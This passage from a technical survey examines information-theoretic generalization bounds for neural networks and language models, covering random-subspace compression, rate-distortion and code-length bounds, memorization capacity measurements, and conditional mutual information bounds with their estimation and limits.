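For a thousand 8-bit values and 95% confidence, the bound is again 0.24. For a bound of 0.1, the code can be up to 997 nats long, whereas Xu and Raginsky's theorem for single runs allows only about 12 nats of mutual information.

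A fixed number of bits gives the same bound for true and random labels. This causes no contradiction here, because a thousand 8-bit values cannot hold the 115,000 nats in a set of random CIFAR-10 labels, so training on those labels would fail.

### Training in a random subspace

In *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks*, Nadjahi, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) reduce the number of trained values without shrinking the network. Before training, they draw a random d × k matrix Θ with perpendicular columns of length 1. The weights are W = ΘW′, and training adjusts only the k numbers in W′. All d weights can still change, but only along k directions. They cite earlier experiments in which k could often be a hundred times smaller than d with little harm to performance.

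The matrix does not depend on the data, so the proof can treat it as known. For a loss between 0 and 1,

gap ≤ E√(I_Θ(W′;S)/(2n))

where I_Θ is the mutual information for one fixed Θ and the expectation runs over random choices of Θ. This quantity is closely related to sliced mutual information, which averages the information between random low-dimensional projections of two variables. The number of samples needed to estimate it depends mainly on k instead of d.

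Nadjahi and colleagues argue that their bound is never looser than Xu and Raginsky's bound for the full weights. The argument works only if W alone contains as much information about the data as W′ and Θ together, which is not always true. Suppose that k = 1 and that W′ is +1 or −1 depending on one bit of data. Θ and −Θ are equally likely, so W = ΘW′ contains no information about the bit, but Θ and W′ together determine it. The method's practical advantage is that W′ is short enough to encode.

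Averaging 50,000 Gaussian vectors with 1,000 coordinates shows the effect of k. If the true mean is zero, the projection does no harm. When k drops from 1,000 to 10, the version of the bound that treats each example separately falls from 6.3 to 0.63. The true gap falls by a larger factor, from 0.04 to 0.0004.

For neural networks, Nadjahi and colleagues also round W′. The program learns a small set of levels during training and replaces each coordinate with the nearest level. Arithmetic coding then gives frequent levels shorter codes. With m levels, the total is at most

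⌈k·H(p)⌉ + m·(16 + ⌈log₂ k⌉) + 2 bits

where H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of how often each level occurs. The middle term covers the list of levels and their frequencies. For k = 1,000 and n = 50,000, the bound on the gap is at most 0.12 with 4 levels, 0.18 with 16 and 0.32 with 256. The last figure is worse than the 0.24 for fixed 8-bit values because the list takes up nearly half of the code.

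The experiments used fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 200 units, which have 199,210 weights for MNIST and 656,810 for CIFAR-10. The bounds were non-vacuous, and test performance stayed good for suitable values of k. Without the projection, even one bit per weight would give bounds of about 1.07 and 2.1, respectively, on the full training sets. In the MNIST tests, using more quantization levels increased both the true generalization gap and the bound.

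For smaller problems they skipped the rounding and estimated the information with MINE. On Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, a network with 10,903 weights exceeded 95% accuracy with ten trained coordinates, and every bound was non-vacuous. But MINE can underestimate the information, so these values lack the guarantee that a code length provides. The nearest-neighbour estimator gave no usable estimate for more than two coordinates.

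### Networks that only lie near a subspace

If k is too small, the network can no longer fit its data. An alternative is to train all the weights and compress them only in the proof. Sefidgaran, Gohari and colleagues (2022), in *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Learning Algorithms*, start from rate-distortion theory, Shannon's account of how many bits a description needs if it may contain some error. They replace W with a compressed version Ŵ whose expected generalization gap differs from that of W by at most ε. If R(ε) is the smallest I(S;Ŵ) that any such version can have, then

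|gap| ≤ √(2σ²·R(ε)/n) + ε

where σ is the sub-Gaussian constant of the loss. Virtual noise is one way of choosing Ŵ, with the flatness term as the error.

The bound can be finite when I(S;W) is infinite. In the Gaussian averaging example, suppose that replacing w with ŵ changes the loss by at most ‖w − ŵ‖². With the numbers above, the bound is 0.04, reached when Ŵ is the same vector for every dataset. The information term is then zero, and the bound consists entirely of the error term. As with the omniscient trajectory of Peng and colleagues, a small bound does not have to come from a measurement of information.

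Another result replaces the number of weights with the rate-distortion dimension, which measures how fast the required code gets longer as the permitted error shrinks. If the trained weights are spread smoothly over a k-dimensional surface, this dimension is k. For large enough n, a loss between 0 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound is √(k·ln(n)/n), which gives 0.05 for k = 10 and 0.47 for k = 1,000.

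Nadjahi and colleagues combine the two ideas for networks that lie near a random subspace. Their bound is

2L·(E‖W − ΘΘᵀW‖ + δ) + C·√(k·ln(2M√k/δ)/(2n))

L is the Lipschitz constant, C is the largest possible loss, M is a limit on the length of the projected weights, and δ is the rounding error. The bound was tested with a three-layer network of 1,794,000 weights on 1,000 MNIST images, with an added penalty on the weights' distance from the subspace. A stronger penalty lowered both the gap and the bound, but with small k it also raised the training and test losses.

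They recommend k = 1,000 with a fairly strong penalty as a good compromise, but the bound is too loose to be informative at that setting. They cap the cross-entropy at 9.2, and with M = 1 and their choice of δ = 1/√n, the bound's second term alone is 18. That term falls below 9.2 only if k is less than about 290. The experiment therefore supports the predicted trend but does not give a useful guarantee.

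The same method improves bounds based on conditional mutual information (CMI), the information the trained weights contain about which example of each pair was used. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) studies a linear loss, −L⟨w, z⟩, with examples of length at most 1 and weights of length at most R. Earlier work had constructed cases in which the standard CMI bound stays near LR however large n is, because the number of weights grows faster than n. Projecting the weights onto a single random direction and adding noise gives a bound of 8LR/√n for any algorithm and any data distribution.

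With L = R = 1 and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.036. For a wider class of non-convex problems, the bound falls only as n^(−1/4), and the projection needs about √n directions. These problems all depend on the weights through inner products with the data, so the theorem does not transfer directly to deep networks.

### Compression bounds for language models

Code-length bounds work best when there are many examples per weight. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but on far fewer documents. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treated each document as one example and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for such models. Its method, SubLoRA, adds a low-rank update to the starting weights and uses a random projection to generate the update's entries from a short trained vector. Without the projection, the low-rank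 update gave a vacuous bound on how often the model's first guess is wrong. Finzi and colleagues object that language models have hundreds of times more weights than documents, so the method has to compress them more than a hundredfold, which badly damages their performance.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens as data points instead. Because tokens in a text are not independent, its guarantee covers the expected loss if each token in the training text were redrawn while the text before it stayed the same, and not the loss on new documents.

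Finzi and colleagues sharpened this approach. Let d be the number of weights, n the number of tokens, b the number of bits per weight after rounding and V the size of the vocabulary. Define q = (d/n)·b·ln 2, the code length per token in nats. Apart from a negligible term, the loss on redrawn tokens exceeds the training loss by at most

q·ln V + s·√q + √(2q) + loss from rounding

where s reflects how much the loss varies between tokens. The guarantee is for the rounded model with its predictions slightly smoothed, so that no token gets a probability near zero. The earlier token-level bound grows with √q times the largest possible loss, whereas here the corresponding term is linear in q.

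For b = 3, V = 50,000 and twenty tokens per weight, Finzi and colleagues estimate that the bound exceeds the training loss by about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing. They evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights, and kept the number of tokens per weight fixed at the value that makes the best use of computing power. Larger models got tighter bounds because their loss varied less between tokens and rounding the weights increased it less.

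More data per weight would help far more than better compression. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per weight. At that ratio, the formula gives an excess of about 0.2 nats per token, even if we keep all 16 bits of every weight.

Rounding still uses bits for every weight, even if the weight holds nothing learned from the data. *Prequential* coding avoids this by encoding the training data instead. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained model. The sender encodes the next batch with the current model, then both train on it, repeating until both have the trained model. The total code length is the area under the training loss curve. It therefore includes the bits needed to encode all the unpredictable detail in the data, which keep adding up even after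 the model has stopped learning.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) removes most of that overhead. A student model generates candidate training batches from its own predictions, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects one so that the accepted batch follows the teacher's distribution. The sender transmits only the position of the accepted batch in the list. If the teacher gives probability 1 to an outcome to which the student gives probability 1/8, the search takes about eight tries and the position takes about 3 bits to send. If the two models agree, the first candidate is accepted. In general, the number of bits sent at each step is close to the KL divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's, and the student's code length is the sum over all steps.

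Computing this length takes about 2.3 times the arithmetic of ordinary training. Sending the model could take far longer, because the expected number of candidates grows exponentially with the divergence.

For language models with the standard ratio of data to weights, Qiu and colleagues report about 1 bit per weight. Their bounds for models with billions of weights are tighter than those from 4-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding does not increase the loss. At 1 bit per weight, the formula of Finzi and colleagues would give about 0.7 nats per token instead of 1.8, ignoring any increase in loss from replacing the teacher with the student. The guarantee applies to the student, a different network whose loss stays close to the teacher's.

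Their code also gives results that a count of weights could not. At the same loss, larger models have shorter codes, and the bound tightens as models and datasets grow together. When a model trains repeatedly on the same data, the code keeps getting longer while the amount of distinct data stays the same, so the bound predicts gradual overfitting.

Later training stages can use even shorter codes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) encodes only the difference between the pretrained weights and the final ones. The pretrained model is then part of the reference distribution, which is valid as long as that model does not depend on the data used in the later stage.

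### How many bits a network stores

Code lengths give an upper bound on the information in the weights. Morris and colleagues measured how much training data a language model retains. They trained GPT-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such a sequence contains exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and there is no pattern to learn. If a trained model assigns probability p to a training sequence, a code based on the model needs −log₂ p bits for it, and the number of bits memorized is 704 minus that length.

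They measured the total savings for datasets of different sizes. The model stored small datasets completely. Beyond a certain dataset size the total stopped rising, and they took this maximum as the model's capacity. Models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, trained for a million steps, stored about 3.6 bits per weight. The average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights.

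Other measurements agree that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights, but not on the constant:

- Adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model, stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight on a small base model in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026). On a randomly initialized base, the figure was 0.71, but one extra trainable number that rescaled the outputs raised it to 3.23.
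- Transformers that had to memorize random labels stored about 0.8 bits per weight in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026).
- *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) estimates 0.5 to 1 bit per weight, and finds that a model which has memorized some sequences memorizes new ones more efficiently.
- For synthetic facts, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits by Allen-Zhu and Li. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that this takes 1,000 exposures to each fact, and that 100 exposures give only 1 bit.

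The constant therefore depends on the task and training length as well as the architecture. Even at 1 bit per weight, a network with ten million weights that filled its capacity would store far too many bits for the bound to be useful on CIFAR-10.

Real text contains patterns, so a model can compress it without having memorized it. Morris and colleagues therefore counted as memorized only the bits that a trained model saved compared with a reference model trained on much more text. Measured against a large reference model, memorization first rose with the size of the dataset and then fell as the model began to generalize. Test loss was highest when the information in the dataset roughly matched the model's capacity, and it dropped quickly for larger datasets. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store examples separately has to learn what the examples have in common.

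They also fitted a formula for how well an observer can identify training examples from their loss, where a score of 0.5 means guessing. For two larger models, with about 124 million and 1.6 billion weights, predictions of 0.55 and 0.95 were within 0.03 of the observed scores. A prediction of 0.75 was too high for both models, where the observed scores were 0.66 and 0.71. The formula implies that identifying typical training examples from their loss fails once a model has trained on a hundred or more tokens per weight.

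### One dataset or an average over datasets

I(S;W) is an average over datasets and training runs, so it is not defined for a single trained network. Morris and colleagues wanted a measure for one dataset and one model, so they used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. The information a model contains about a dataset is then the length of the dataset's shortest description minus the length of its shortest description given the model. No algorithm can compute these lengths in general, so they use code lengths computed from the models' predictions instead.

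The two notions can differ greatly. If only one dataset could ever arise, I(S;W) would be zero, because there would be no uncertainty for the weights to reduce. But a network that has memorized that dataset can still shorten the dataset's description by millions of bits. Morris and colleagues show that when datasets vary, the two notions agree on average, up to a constant.

The mutual information is I(S;W) = H(S) − H(S|W), and for random sequences H(S) is known exactly. A code that uses the model cannot be shorter, on average, than H(S|W), so the average number of bits saved is a lower bound on I(S;W). The limit McAllester and Stratos proved does not apply here, because it concerns methods that must work for unknown distributions, and the experimenters chose this distribution.

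The largest model in their capacity table has 6.86 million weights and stored about 25 million bits at 16-bit precision. Its weights occupy 110 million bits, so for a dataset that fills the model, I(S;W) lies between these two numbers. Only the upper number could support a guarantee about generalization. For real text, H(S) is unknown and the estimate depends on the choice of reference model, so it is no longer a proven bound in either direction.

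The range is wide partly because the measurement counts only information that affects the model's predictions. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit weights doubles the upper limit but raises measured memorization by only 9%. I(S;W) would also include any information in the extra bits that doesn't affect predictions.

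## Measuring the information in predictions and losses

Measuring the information in a network's predictions leaves out anything stored in the weights that doesn't affect those predictions, but the distribution of the data is still unknown. In 2020 Steinke and Zakynthinou avoided this problem by asking how much information a trained network contains about a series of coin flips, whose distribution is known exactly.

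### One coin flip per pair

Suppose we draw 2n examples and arrange them in n pairs. For each pair, we flip a fair coin Uᵢ. If it shows 0, the first example goes into the training set and the second is left out. If it shows 1, they swap roles. The training set then consists of n independent examples, as usual, and the n left-out examples are fresh test data.

The conditional mutual information (CMI) is

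CMI = I(W; U | Z̃)

where Z̃ is the list of all pairs and U the list of all coins. Imagine an observer who knows both examples of every pair and tries to tell which ones the network was trained on. CMI is the information that the weights give this observer. For a loss between 0 and 1, in the form that Harutyunyan and colleagues give in their work on black-box algorithms,

|gap| ≤ √(2·CMI/n)

The proof follows the one for Xu and Raginsky's bound. With the pairs fixed, let ΔLᵢ be the loss on the second example of pair i minus the loss on the first. The loss on the unused example minus the loss on the training example is ΔLᵢ if the coin shows 0 and −ΔLᵢ if it shows 1. The gap is the average of these signed differences. If the coins were replaced with fresh ones that had no influence on training, each signed difference would have mean zero and lie between −1 and 1, so the average would be sub-Gaussian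 with constant 1/√n. Donsker and Varadhan's inequality then gives the bound.

The gap is therefore a correlation between coins and losses. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (Wang and Mao, 2023) compares it with Rademacher complexity, which takes the largest such correlation that any weights could achieve, while the gap involves only the weights that training returns. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) starts from the same correlation and extends the construction to learners that make a series of decisions.

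### Finite but often too large

The coins have an entropy of n ln 2 nats, so CMI cannot exceed that, however the network is trained. The chain rule shows what the construction leaves out:

I(S;W) = I(Z̃;W) + CMI

The first term on the right is the information the weights contain about the pool of 2n examples. CMI omits this term, which can be infinite.

Still, a finite bound can be vacuous. With a fixed random seed, different selections from the pool almost always lead to different weights, so the weights determine every coin. For n = 50,000, CMI is then 34,657 nats and the bound is √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18. The bound is already vacuous at 25,000 nats, where it reaches 1. The average of 50,000 Gaussian vectors also determines every coin, although its generalization gap is tiny.

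### From weights to predictions

Harutyunyan and colleagues replace the weights with the network's predictions. Let Fᵢ be its two predictions for pair i. For a loss between 0 and 1,

|gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ E√(2·I(Fᵢ;Uᵢ))

Here the information is computed for fixed pairs, and the expectation is over the pairs. Once the pairs are known, the predictions are a function of the weights, so by the data processing inequality they contain no more information about the coins than the weights do. Harutyunyan and colleagues also prove that using groups of several pairs never gives a tighter bound than using one pair at a time, which is the easiest version to compute.

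A classifier with a single weight shows how much this can help. It labels a number x as positive if x is above a threshold w, and training stores the whole training set in the last decimal places of w. With n = 50,000, the weight reveals all the coins and the bound is 1.18. But a threshold can split 100,000 numbers in only 100,001 ways, so all the predictions together contain at most 11.5 nats of information about the coins, and the joint version of the bound is at most 0.021.

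The same counting argument works for any binary classifier with a finite VC dimension v. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that, when n is much larger than v, the classifier's predictions contain at most about v·ln(2en/v) nats about the coins, whatever the training algorithm. For v = 10 and n = 50,000, this is 102 nats, which gives a generalization bound of 0.064.

The observer needs the predictions on both examples of a pair. Suppose an algorithm memorizes its training examples and gives the same answer to everything else. Its generalization gap is large, but an observer who sees only its predictions on unused examples learns nothing, because those predictions never vary. An observer who sees only the training predictions can often work out which examples they belong to by comparing them with the known labels, which makes the bound too loose.

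### Losses and loss differences

Predictions still contain details that don't matter for the gap, such as which wrong class the network chose. Hellström and Durisi (2022) therefore replaced the two predictions with the two losses. Wang and Mao kept only the difference between the two losses, ΔLᵢ. The table shows what each step removes for a ten-class problem with the 0-1 loss.

| What the observer sees | Possible values | What no longer counts |
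|---|---|---|
| Weights | Vectors of d numbers | Nothing |
| Two predictions | 100 | Anything in the weights that doesn't affect these predictions |
| Two losses | 4 | Which wrong class the network chose |
| Loss difference | 3 | Whether both answers were right or both wrong |

Each row contains at most as much information about the coin as the row above. The difference ΔLᵢ is enough for the proof, since the gap depends only on ΔLᵢ and the sign given by the coin. The estimation problem therefore no longer involves millions of weights, only the dependence between a single number and a coin flip.

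Wang and Mao also proved a version for an observer who does not know the pairs:

|gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √(2·I(ΔLᵢ;Uᵢ))

Knowing the pairs can only help an observer, so this information is never larger than the average information given the pairs. The bound can still be looser, because it depends on whether the square root is taken before or after averaging. Suppose 5% of examples are so unusual that the network gets them right only if it has trained on them, and it gets all others right. The training error is then zero and the true gap is 0.05.

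| Form of the bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Pairs known, information averaged before the square root | 0.37 |
| Pairs unknown | 0.26 |
| Pairs known, square root taken before averaging | 0.11 |

The last form is the tightest because the information is concentrated in the roughly 10% of pairs that contain an unusual example. Wang and Mao also found it tighter than the form with unknown pairs on synthetic data that a linear classifier could separate perfectly. On data the classifier could not separate, the form with unknown pairs was tighter.

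### Estimating the information by retraining

Harutyunyan and colleagues estimate their bound as follows, and the procedure for loss differences is the same.

1. Draw 2n examples and pair them. Repeat this k₁ times.
2. For each set of pairs, flip all the coins k₂ times and train a network on each selection. This takes k₁k₂ training runs.
3. For each pair, count how often every outcome occurs with each side of the coin, and put the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimator.
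4. Take the square root for each pair, then average over the pairs and the k₁ sets.

The following invented counts are for one pair and 40 training runs with the 0-1 loss.

| | ΔL = −1 | ΔL = 0 | ΔL = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin shows 0 | 1 | 13 | 6 |
| Coin shows 1 | 6 | 13 | 1 |

Each cell containing a 6 has a frequency of 6/40 = 0.15. If the loss difference were independent of the coin, that frequency would be 7/40 × 1/2 = 0.0875. These two cells add 2 × 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.0875) = 0.162 nats. The two cells containing a 1 subtract 0.063 nats, and the middle column adds nothing. The estimate is 0.099 nats, so this pair contributes √(2 × 0.099) = 0.45 to the average. Its measured gap is (6 − 1)/20 = 0.25. If ten pairs in a hundred have these counts and the others always have a loss difference of zero, the bound is 0.045 and the gap is 0.025.

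The difference can leave out information that the two losses contain. Suppose that, in the same runs, when the coin shows 0, all 13 runs in the middle column got both examples right, but when it shows 1, three of the 13 got both wrong. The two losses then contain 0.16 nats about the coin, and the pair's contribution rises to 0.56, although its gap is still 0.25.

McAllester and Stratos's limit does not matter here, because a coin flip contains only 0.69 nats. The plug-in estimator is biased, usually upward, by an amount that Harutyunyan and colleagues put at the order of 1/k₂. If a pair's loss difference varies between runs but is independent of the coin, the estimate from 40 runs will still be about 0.025 nats on average. The pair then adds about 0.2 to the bound when it should add zero. Pairs whose outcome never changes have no such bias.

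### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Harutyunyan and colleagues first trained a network with four convolutional layers and about 200,000 weights to tell handwritten fours from nines. They fixed the random seed, so training was deterministic. They used between 75 and 4,000 training examples. For each sample size, they used five sets of pairs and made 30 selections from each, for a total of 150 training runs. The bound from predictions was below 1 and fairly close to the gap even with 75 examples. A version with about 3 million weights gave almost the same results, and its gap was about 0.01 with 4,000 examples.

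The CIFAR-10 experiment used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection, and then trained for 40 more epochs on 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. It used one set of pairs and 40 selections. The bound was always about three times the gap. With 20,000 images, the gap was 0.05 and the bound was 0.16.

They also trained with SGLD to compare their bound with the one Negrea and colleagues derived from gradient incoherence. On 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, after one epoch, the gap was about 0.02, the bound from predictions was about 0.1 and the incoherence bound was about 0.45. On the fours and nines, the incoherence bound was better for the first 12 epochs. It then kept growing, while the bound from predictions followed the gap closely after epoch 16.

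Early in training, the bound from predictions was large even though the gap was almost zero. Harutyunyan and colleagues relate this to membership attacks, which try to identify training examples from a model's answers and sometimes succeed on models that generalize well. The estimator's bias may also contribute, because predictions probably vary most between runs at the start of training, and 30 runs are few enough for accidental dependence to affect the estimate.

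Wang and Mao repeated these experiments with their own bounds. The strongest competing bound, by Hellström and Durisi, compares training and test error using the KL divergence between two biased coin flips. A version of Wang and Mao's bound with an added term for the variation in training losses was clearly tighter on both datasets. In the SGLD experiment, this version was looser than the incoherence bound only before the fifth epoch.

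### Removing the square root

The square root in these bounds comes from treating every loss difference as if it could be as large as 1, although for an accurate network most are zero. For the 0-1 loss and zero training error, Wang and Mao avoid it entirely:

gap = (1/(n ln 2)) Σᵢ I(ΔLᵢ;Uᵢ)

This is an equality. With zero training error, the loss difference is nonzero only if the network gets the unused example wrong. The observer can then tell from the sign how the coin landed, which is ln 2 nats of information. When the difference is zero, the observer learns nothing. The average information is therefore ln 2 times the test error. In the case with 5% unusual examples, it is 0.0347 nats, and the formula gives exactly 0.05.

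If the training error is not zero, Wang and Mao use the loss on a single example. Let J be the average information, in nats, that this loss gives about whether the example was in the training set. They prove that

test error ≤ training error + 4J + 4√(training error × J)

For a training error of 0.01 and a test error of 0.06, J is 0.0102 nats. This gives an upper bound of 0.091 on the test error, while the square-root bound for single losses gives 0.30.

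Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exactly Tight Information-theoretic Generalization Bounds via Binary Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, closed the remaining difference. The quantity in their title compares two error rates. For a training error a and a test error b, it is

h((a + b)/2) − ½h(a) − ½h(b)

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For the 0-1 loss it is exactly J. Half of the examples in the pool are training examples, so the chance of a wrong answer on a random example is (a + b)/2, and the first term is the entropy of its loss. The other two terms are the entropy that remains once we know whether the example was used. Given a and J, one can solve for b. In the last example, the solution is a test error of 0.06.

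Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, prove the equality for the 0-1 loss and any algorithm that is unaffected by the order of its training examples. They write that earlier exact results needed zero training error, although Dong and colleagues state theirs for general randomized algorithms and any bounded loss. The extension to bounded losses relies on turning losses into binary variables. For example, one can replace a loss of 0.3 with a random value that is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, which leaves the average unchanged.

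The formula comes from data processing applied to a yes-or-no question, whether some event occurs. Two distributions must be at least as far apart as the probabilities they give to any one event. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) derives bounds of this kind for many divergences, including the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and shows that data processing gives the best possible result for a single event.

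### Leaving out one example

The paired construction needs as many unused examples as training examples. A leave-one-out version, as *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information* (2024) notes, reduces the pool from 2n examples to n + 1. A random index K determines which example stays out of the training set, and the observer tries to guess K from the weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, Lu and colleagues give the bound as

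gap ≤ ((n + 1)/n)·√(½·I(W;K|Z̃))

where Z̃ is now the list of n + 1 examples. Only n + 1 training sets are possible, compared with 2ⁿ in the paired version, so for small n a program can go through all of them.

The information is at most ln(n + 1), or 10.8 nats for n = 50,000. The formula does not divide the information by n, so the bound becomes vacuous at about 2 nats, and a bound of 0.1 requires at most 0.02 nats. Deterministic training with a fixed seed typically reveals the index, so the information reaches its maximum and the bound is 2.3.

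Lu and colleagues show how loose the bound can be, using a learner that averages n of n + 1 coin flips, each 0 or 1, under squared loss. For fair flips the generalization gap is 1/(2n), or 0.00001 for n = 50,000. An observer who knows all n + 1 flips can tell from the average whether the omitted flip was a 0 or a 1. The average therefore gives the observer 0.69 nats of information for any n, so the bound stays near 0.59 as the gap shrinks toward zero.

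The problem arises because the observer knows all the other flips. If the observer knows only one example, they can learn much less from the average about whether that example was used, and Lu and colleagues find that the leave-one-out bound then shrinks as n grows. Leaving out more examples also helps. With m examples left out of n + m, the ordinary CMI bound improved in this problem as m grew, approaching Xu and Raginsky's bound. In general, if the number of possible weight vectors is finite, the CMI tends to I(S;W) as m goes to infinity, because knowing a sufficiently large pool is then no more helpful than knowing the distribution.

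### The unused examples already measure the gap

The strongest objection to all these measurements is that they require everything needed to measure the gap between training and test error directly. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 20,000 training images, each run leaves another 20,000 unused. Testing the network on those images gives its test error to within 0.7 percentage points at 95% confidence, and the training error is known exactly. This requires only one network. The information bound required 40, and it gave a guarantee of 0.16 for a gap of 0.05. Harutyunyan and colleagues computed the true gap from the same runs.

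An engineer would also normally train the final network on all the available data, but the paired construction leaves half of it out of training.

The objection is stronger for the exactly tight formulas. With the 0-1 loss, the single-loss information depends only on the training error and the test error, so solving the formula for the test error returns the value used to compute the information. A network that memorizes random labels has a high J because its test error is high, and the formula does not independently explain that error. Peng and colleagues' bound for SGD was tight for a similar reason.

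When loss differences can take many values, another problem is that mutual information does not depend on their size. Suppose training on an example always lowers its loss to 0.001 below that of its unused partner. The sign of the difference then reveals the coin flip, so the information is 0.69 nats and the bound is 1.18, but the gap is only 0.001. Multiplying the bound by the typical size of the difference lowers it to about 0.0012, but the typical size is itself 0.001 and bounds the gap without any reference to information.

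Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, shows that this also happens for a class of linear predictors that includes regularized logistic regression. For some data distributions, bounds based on the full range of the loss stay above a constant, even though the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Rescaling by the root-mean-square loss difference restores the right order, but Yueksel points out that this root-mean-square is already a bound of the same order, without any information term.

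One reply is that a proof can bound the information without measuring it. The VC calculation above, for example, needs no retraining and no unused data. Harutyunyan and colleagues also prove a bound for ensembles, which combine the predictions of several independently trained models. The information that the combined prediction contains about the coins is at most the sum of the information in each model's predictions. This is useful because the gap of a complicated ensemble is hard to derive from the gaps of its members.

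They also bound the generalization gap of a deterministic algorithm by how much its prediction on an example changes when another example replaces it in the training set. If the root-mean-square change is 0.001, the model has one output, and the loss changes no faster than the prediction, their bound is 0.09. A direct argument that doesn't use information gives a much tighter bound. Once the example is replaced, it is fresh test data, so the gap equals the expected change in its loss, which is at most 0.001.

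A better defence is that the information can reveal something that the gap doesn't. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the average of √(2I) over pairs was 0.16. No pair can contain more than 0.69 nats, so the two predictions for a pair contained at most 0.094 nats on average. The weights from deterministic training typically contain the full 0.69 nats about each coin, so at most about a seventh of their information about membership is visible in the predictions for the pair itself. This comparison, which can't be made from test error alone, helps explain why bounds based on weights fail.

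The measurements are also relevant to privacy, because guessing a coin is the same task as a membership attack on one pair. The conditional information limits how well an attacker who knows the pair can do on average. An average gap near zero does not, because large differences on individual pairs can cancel out.

These results don't explain how training produces weights whose predictions reveal so little. Information is easier to estimate in the losses than in the weights because the network can be treated as a black box, but this leaves out the gradients, noise and curvature that earlier bounds tried to connect with the generalization gap. Haghifam and colleagues' analysis of SGLD combined coin flips with gradients, but it measured the information in the weights. Wang and Mao leave open the question of whether bounds based on losses or predictions could use the training path in a similar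 way.

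## When accurate learning forces the information to be large

Even if we could compute I(S;W) exactly for any learner, the resulting bound would fail to explain good generalization in some problems. Sometimes the weights contain harmless details about the data that the learner could have left out. In other problems, any accurate learner must store a lot of information about its training data, even though its generalization gap is close to zero.

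### Two perpendicular inputs

*An Effective Gram Matrix Characterizes Generalization in Deep Networks* (Yang and Chaudhari, 2025) studies a regression problem with only two possible examples, which are equally likely. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, with labels y₁ and y₂. Training starts at w = 0 and uses gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the squared loss ½(w·x − y)². If the dataset contains both examples, the loss eventually falls to zero on both. One example keeps a nonzero loss only if all n draws produce the other, so the average gap between test and training loss shrinks in proportion to 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 50 and labels of ±1, the gap is 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

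Information bounds for SGLD add up the gradient variance along the training path. Yang and Chaudhari adapt this sum to noiseless training and get (y₁² + y₂²)/(4(n − 1)), or 0.01. The sum is too large because it leaves out contraction. Two runs on slightly different datasets drift apart while their gradients differ, but later gradients pull them back together. For the average loss difference Δ between such runs, they derive

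dΔ/dt = −cΔ + ε

where ε is the gradient variance divided by n − 1 and c measures the contraction. Here c is about ½, and setting it to zero gives the estimate of 0.01. With the contraction included, their estimate for a small MNIST network trained with SGD was 0.43, and the true gap was 0.42. But measuring c requires retraining with some examples left out, and those runs already reveal the gap.

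After training time t, the prediction for x₁ is y₁(1 − e^(−kt/n)), where k is the number of copies of the first example. At any finite time, k can therefore be computed exactly from the weights, and the exact mutual information I(S;W) is the entropy of k, about ½ ln(πen/2). For n = 50 this is 2.7 nats, which gives a bound of 0.08, while the true gap at t = 10 is about 0.00001. The bound shrinks only like √(ln n/n). In the limit of infinite training, the weights have only three possible values, the information drops to 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ nats, and the bound drops to 10⁻⁸. Late in training, rounding the weights would have almost the same effect.

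### Thresholds

Rounding can make a classifier inaccurate. A threshold classifier fits its training data only if its threshold w lies between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. That gap may be tiny, and its size isn't known in advance, so no fixed amount of noise or rounding preserves accuracy for every data distribution.

Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2018) showed that if a learner always returns a threshold consistent with its data, then for some distributions the information in that threshold must grow without bound as the number of possible inputs grows. Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2018) extended the result to classes of VC dimension v, for which such learners need at least about v·log log(N/v) bits when there are N possible inputs. Livni and Moran later removed the restriction on the type of learner, as Livni (2023) recounts in *Information Theoretic Lower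 Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*.

The double logarithm grows so slowly that log₂ log₂ N is only 6 for inputs stored in 64 bits. The result therefore matters more for theory that allows real-valued inputs than for computers. CMI avoids the problem because the observer already knows the candidate examples.

### Accurate learning with many weights

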